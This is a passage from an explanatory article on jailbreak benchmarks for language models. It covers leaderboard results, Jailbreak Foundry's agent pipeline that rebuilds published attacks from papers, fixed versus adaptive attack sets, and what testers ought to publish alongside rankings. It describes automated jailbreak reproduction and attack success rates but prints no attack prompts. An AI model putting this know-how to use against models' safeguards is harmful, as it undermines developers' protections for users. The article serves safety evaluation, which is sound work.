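The results separate the weakest models from the rest but don't settle the order at the top. Gemini 1.5 Pro had 8 highly harmful responses, plus or minus 8, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in fifth place, had 16, plus or minus 10. GPT-4o was last with 67. Scale AI marked the leaderboard as deprecated in January 2025, so it doesn't rank current models.

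Jailbreak Foundry automates this work to keep benchmarks current. One AI agent reads the paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. Rebuilding an attack takes 28.2 minutes on average. The resulting ASRs are on average only 0.26 points higher than those in the original papers, partly because differences in opposite directions cancel out. ASRs for individual attacks range from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, and the average absolute difference is about six points.

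The errors also depend on whether the agents had the original code. Reproductions of the 22 attacks with public code averaged about two points above the published rates, while the eight rebuilt from the paper alone averaged about 4.5 points below. In a separate test of five attacks, the mean ASR was 86.3% with the original code and 66.5% without it. A faulty reproduction can make every model look safer than it is, though it affects their ranking less.

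Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make attacks easier to misuse on a large scale. They describe it as a tool for authorised testing and call for responsible release, but the code is public. Scale AI and FAR.AI are more cautious. Scale AI shares its results for each tactic only with developers, and FAR.AI withholds some of its attacks. Keeping prompts secret also helps a benchmark stay current for longer, because developers can't train on prompts they haven't seen, but it prevents outsiders from checking the ranking.

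### Fixed sets and adaptive testing

A fixed set of attacks lets testers compare models released years apart, but over time it increasingly measures how familiar models are with those attacks. Adaptive testing is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the results depend on the attacker's skill, which changes as people and attacker models improve. Updating a fixed set is a compromise, but it can make comparisons between scores from different years misleading.

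Suppose the first version of a benchmark contains the four attacks in Luo and Han's set other than PRS, and the second version adds PRS. A tester who runs Llama 2 on the first version and Llama 3 on the second gets 73.5% and 73.4%, which looks like no change between generations. But on the second version Llama 2 scores 59.2%, so the difference between the two published scores is

$$73.4 - 73.5 = \underbrace{(73.4 - 59.2)}_{\text{change of model}} + \underbrace{(59.2 - 73.5)}_{\text{change of attacks}}$$

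Llama 3 is 6.8 points more robust than Llama 2 on the first version of the benchmark but 14.2 points less robust on the second. Testers need to run old models on each new version to separate the effect of the model from that of the attacks. They can do this with open-weight models, but companies eventually withdraw hosted ones.

Research on image classifiers offers a precedent. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on every classifier so that their scores are comparable. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks that lower a classifier's accuracy further, which corrects scores that are too high.

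If a benchmark counts a request as broken when any attack succeeds, adding a near-copy of an attack hardly changes the result, which is an advantage over averaging. This method works less well for jailbreaks than for image attacks, which usually have strict limits on how far they can change a picture and so leave more room for differences between models. Over Luo and Han's five attacks, the resulting ASR would be at least 97% for every model except Claude, so five of the six models would be nearly tied. Chao and colleagues, who cite RobustBench as a forerunner, identify another difficulty: researchers have no standard definition of a successful jailbreak.

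A jailbreak benchmark could keep a fixed core of attacks for comparison over time, add new attacks in each version, and report results for adaptive attacks in a separate column. Readers could then see whether a model improved only on the old attacks.

### What to publish with a ranking

The most important thing to publish is each model's numerical ASR under each attack. Readers can then exclude an attack they consider unfair, or give more weight to one that matters to them. Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard* lets readers compare results by attack as well as by model. Cisco (2026), a networking company that sells AI security products, recommends publishing ASRs by attack family with every model release. Results by family are also a reasonable compromise when a more detailed breakdown would reveal too much to attackers.

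Testers who report a mean should also report the range of ranks each model gets when they leave out one attack at a time. For Luo and Han's five attacks, Claude would always rank first, and Llama 2 would rank anywhere from second to fourth.

Readers also need the versions of the model, attack code, request list and judge, along with the system prompt and the attack budget. Goel and colleagues recommend keeping a log of prompts, responses, times and attack settings for auditors. It helps to know when each attack was published and which models its developers used, since the date affects how familiar a target model is with the attack, and the developers' choice of models affects how well the attack suits that target.

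Finally, a combination that nobody tested should appear as a blank and not as a zero. If a model has a mean of $\bar{a}$ over $t$ of $k$ attacks, its mean over all $k$ must lie between

$$\frac{t\,\bar{a}}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{t\,\bar{a} + 100\,(k-t)}{k}$$

HarmBench reports results for Gemini Pro in only eight of the 16 columns. Their mean is about 22.5%, so the model's mean over all 16 could be anywhere from about 11% to 61%. R2D2's mean over all 16 is about 19%, which falls within that range, so the published results can't show which of the two has the lower average.
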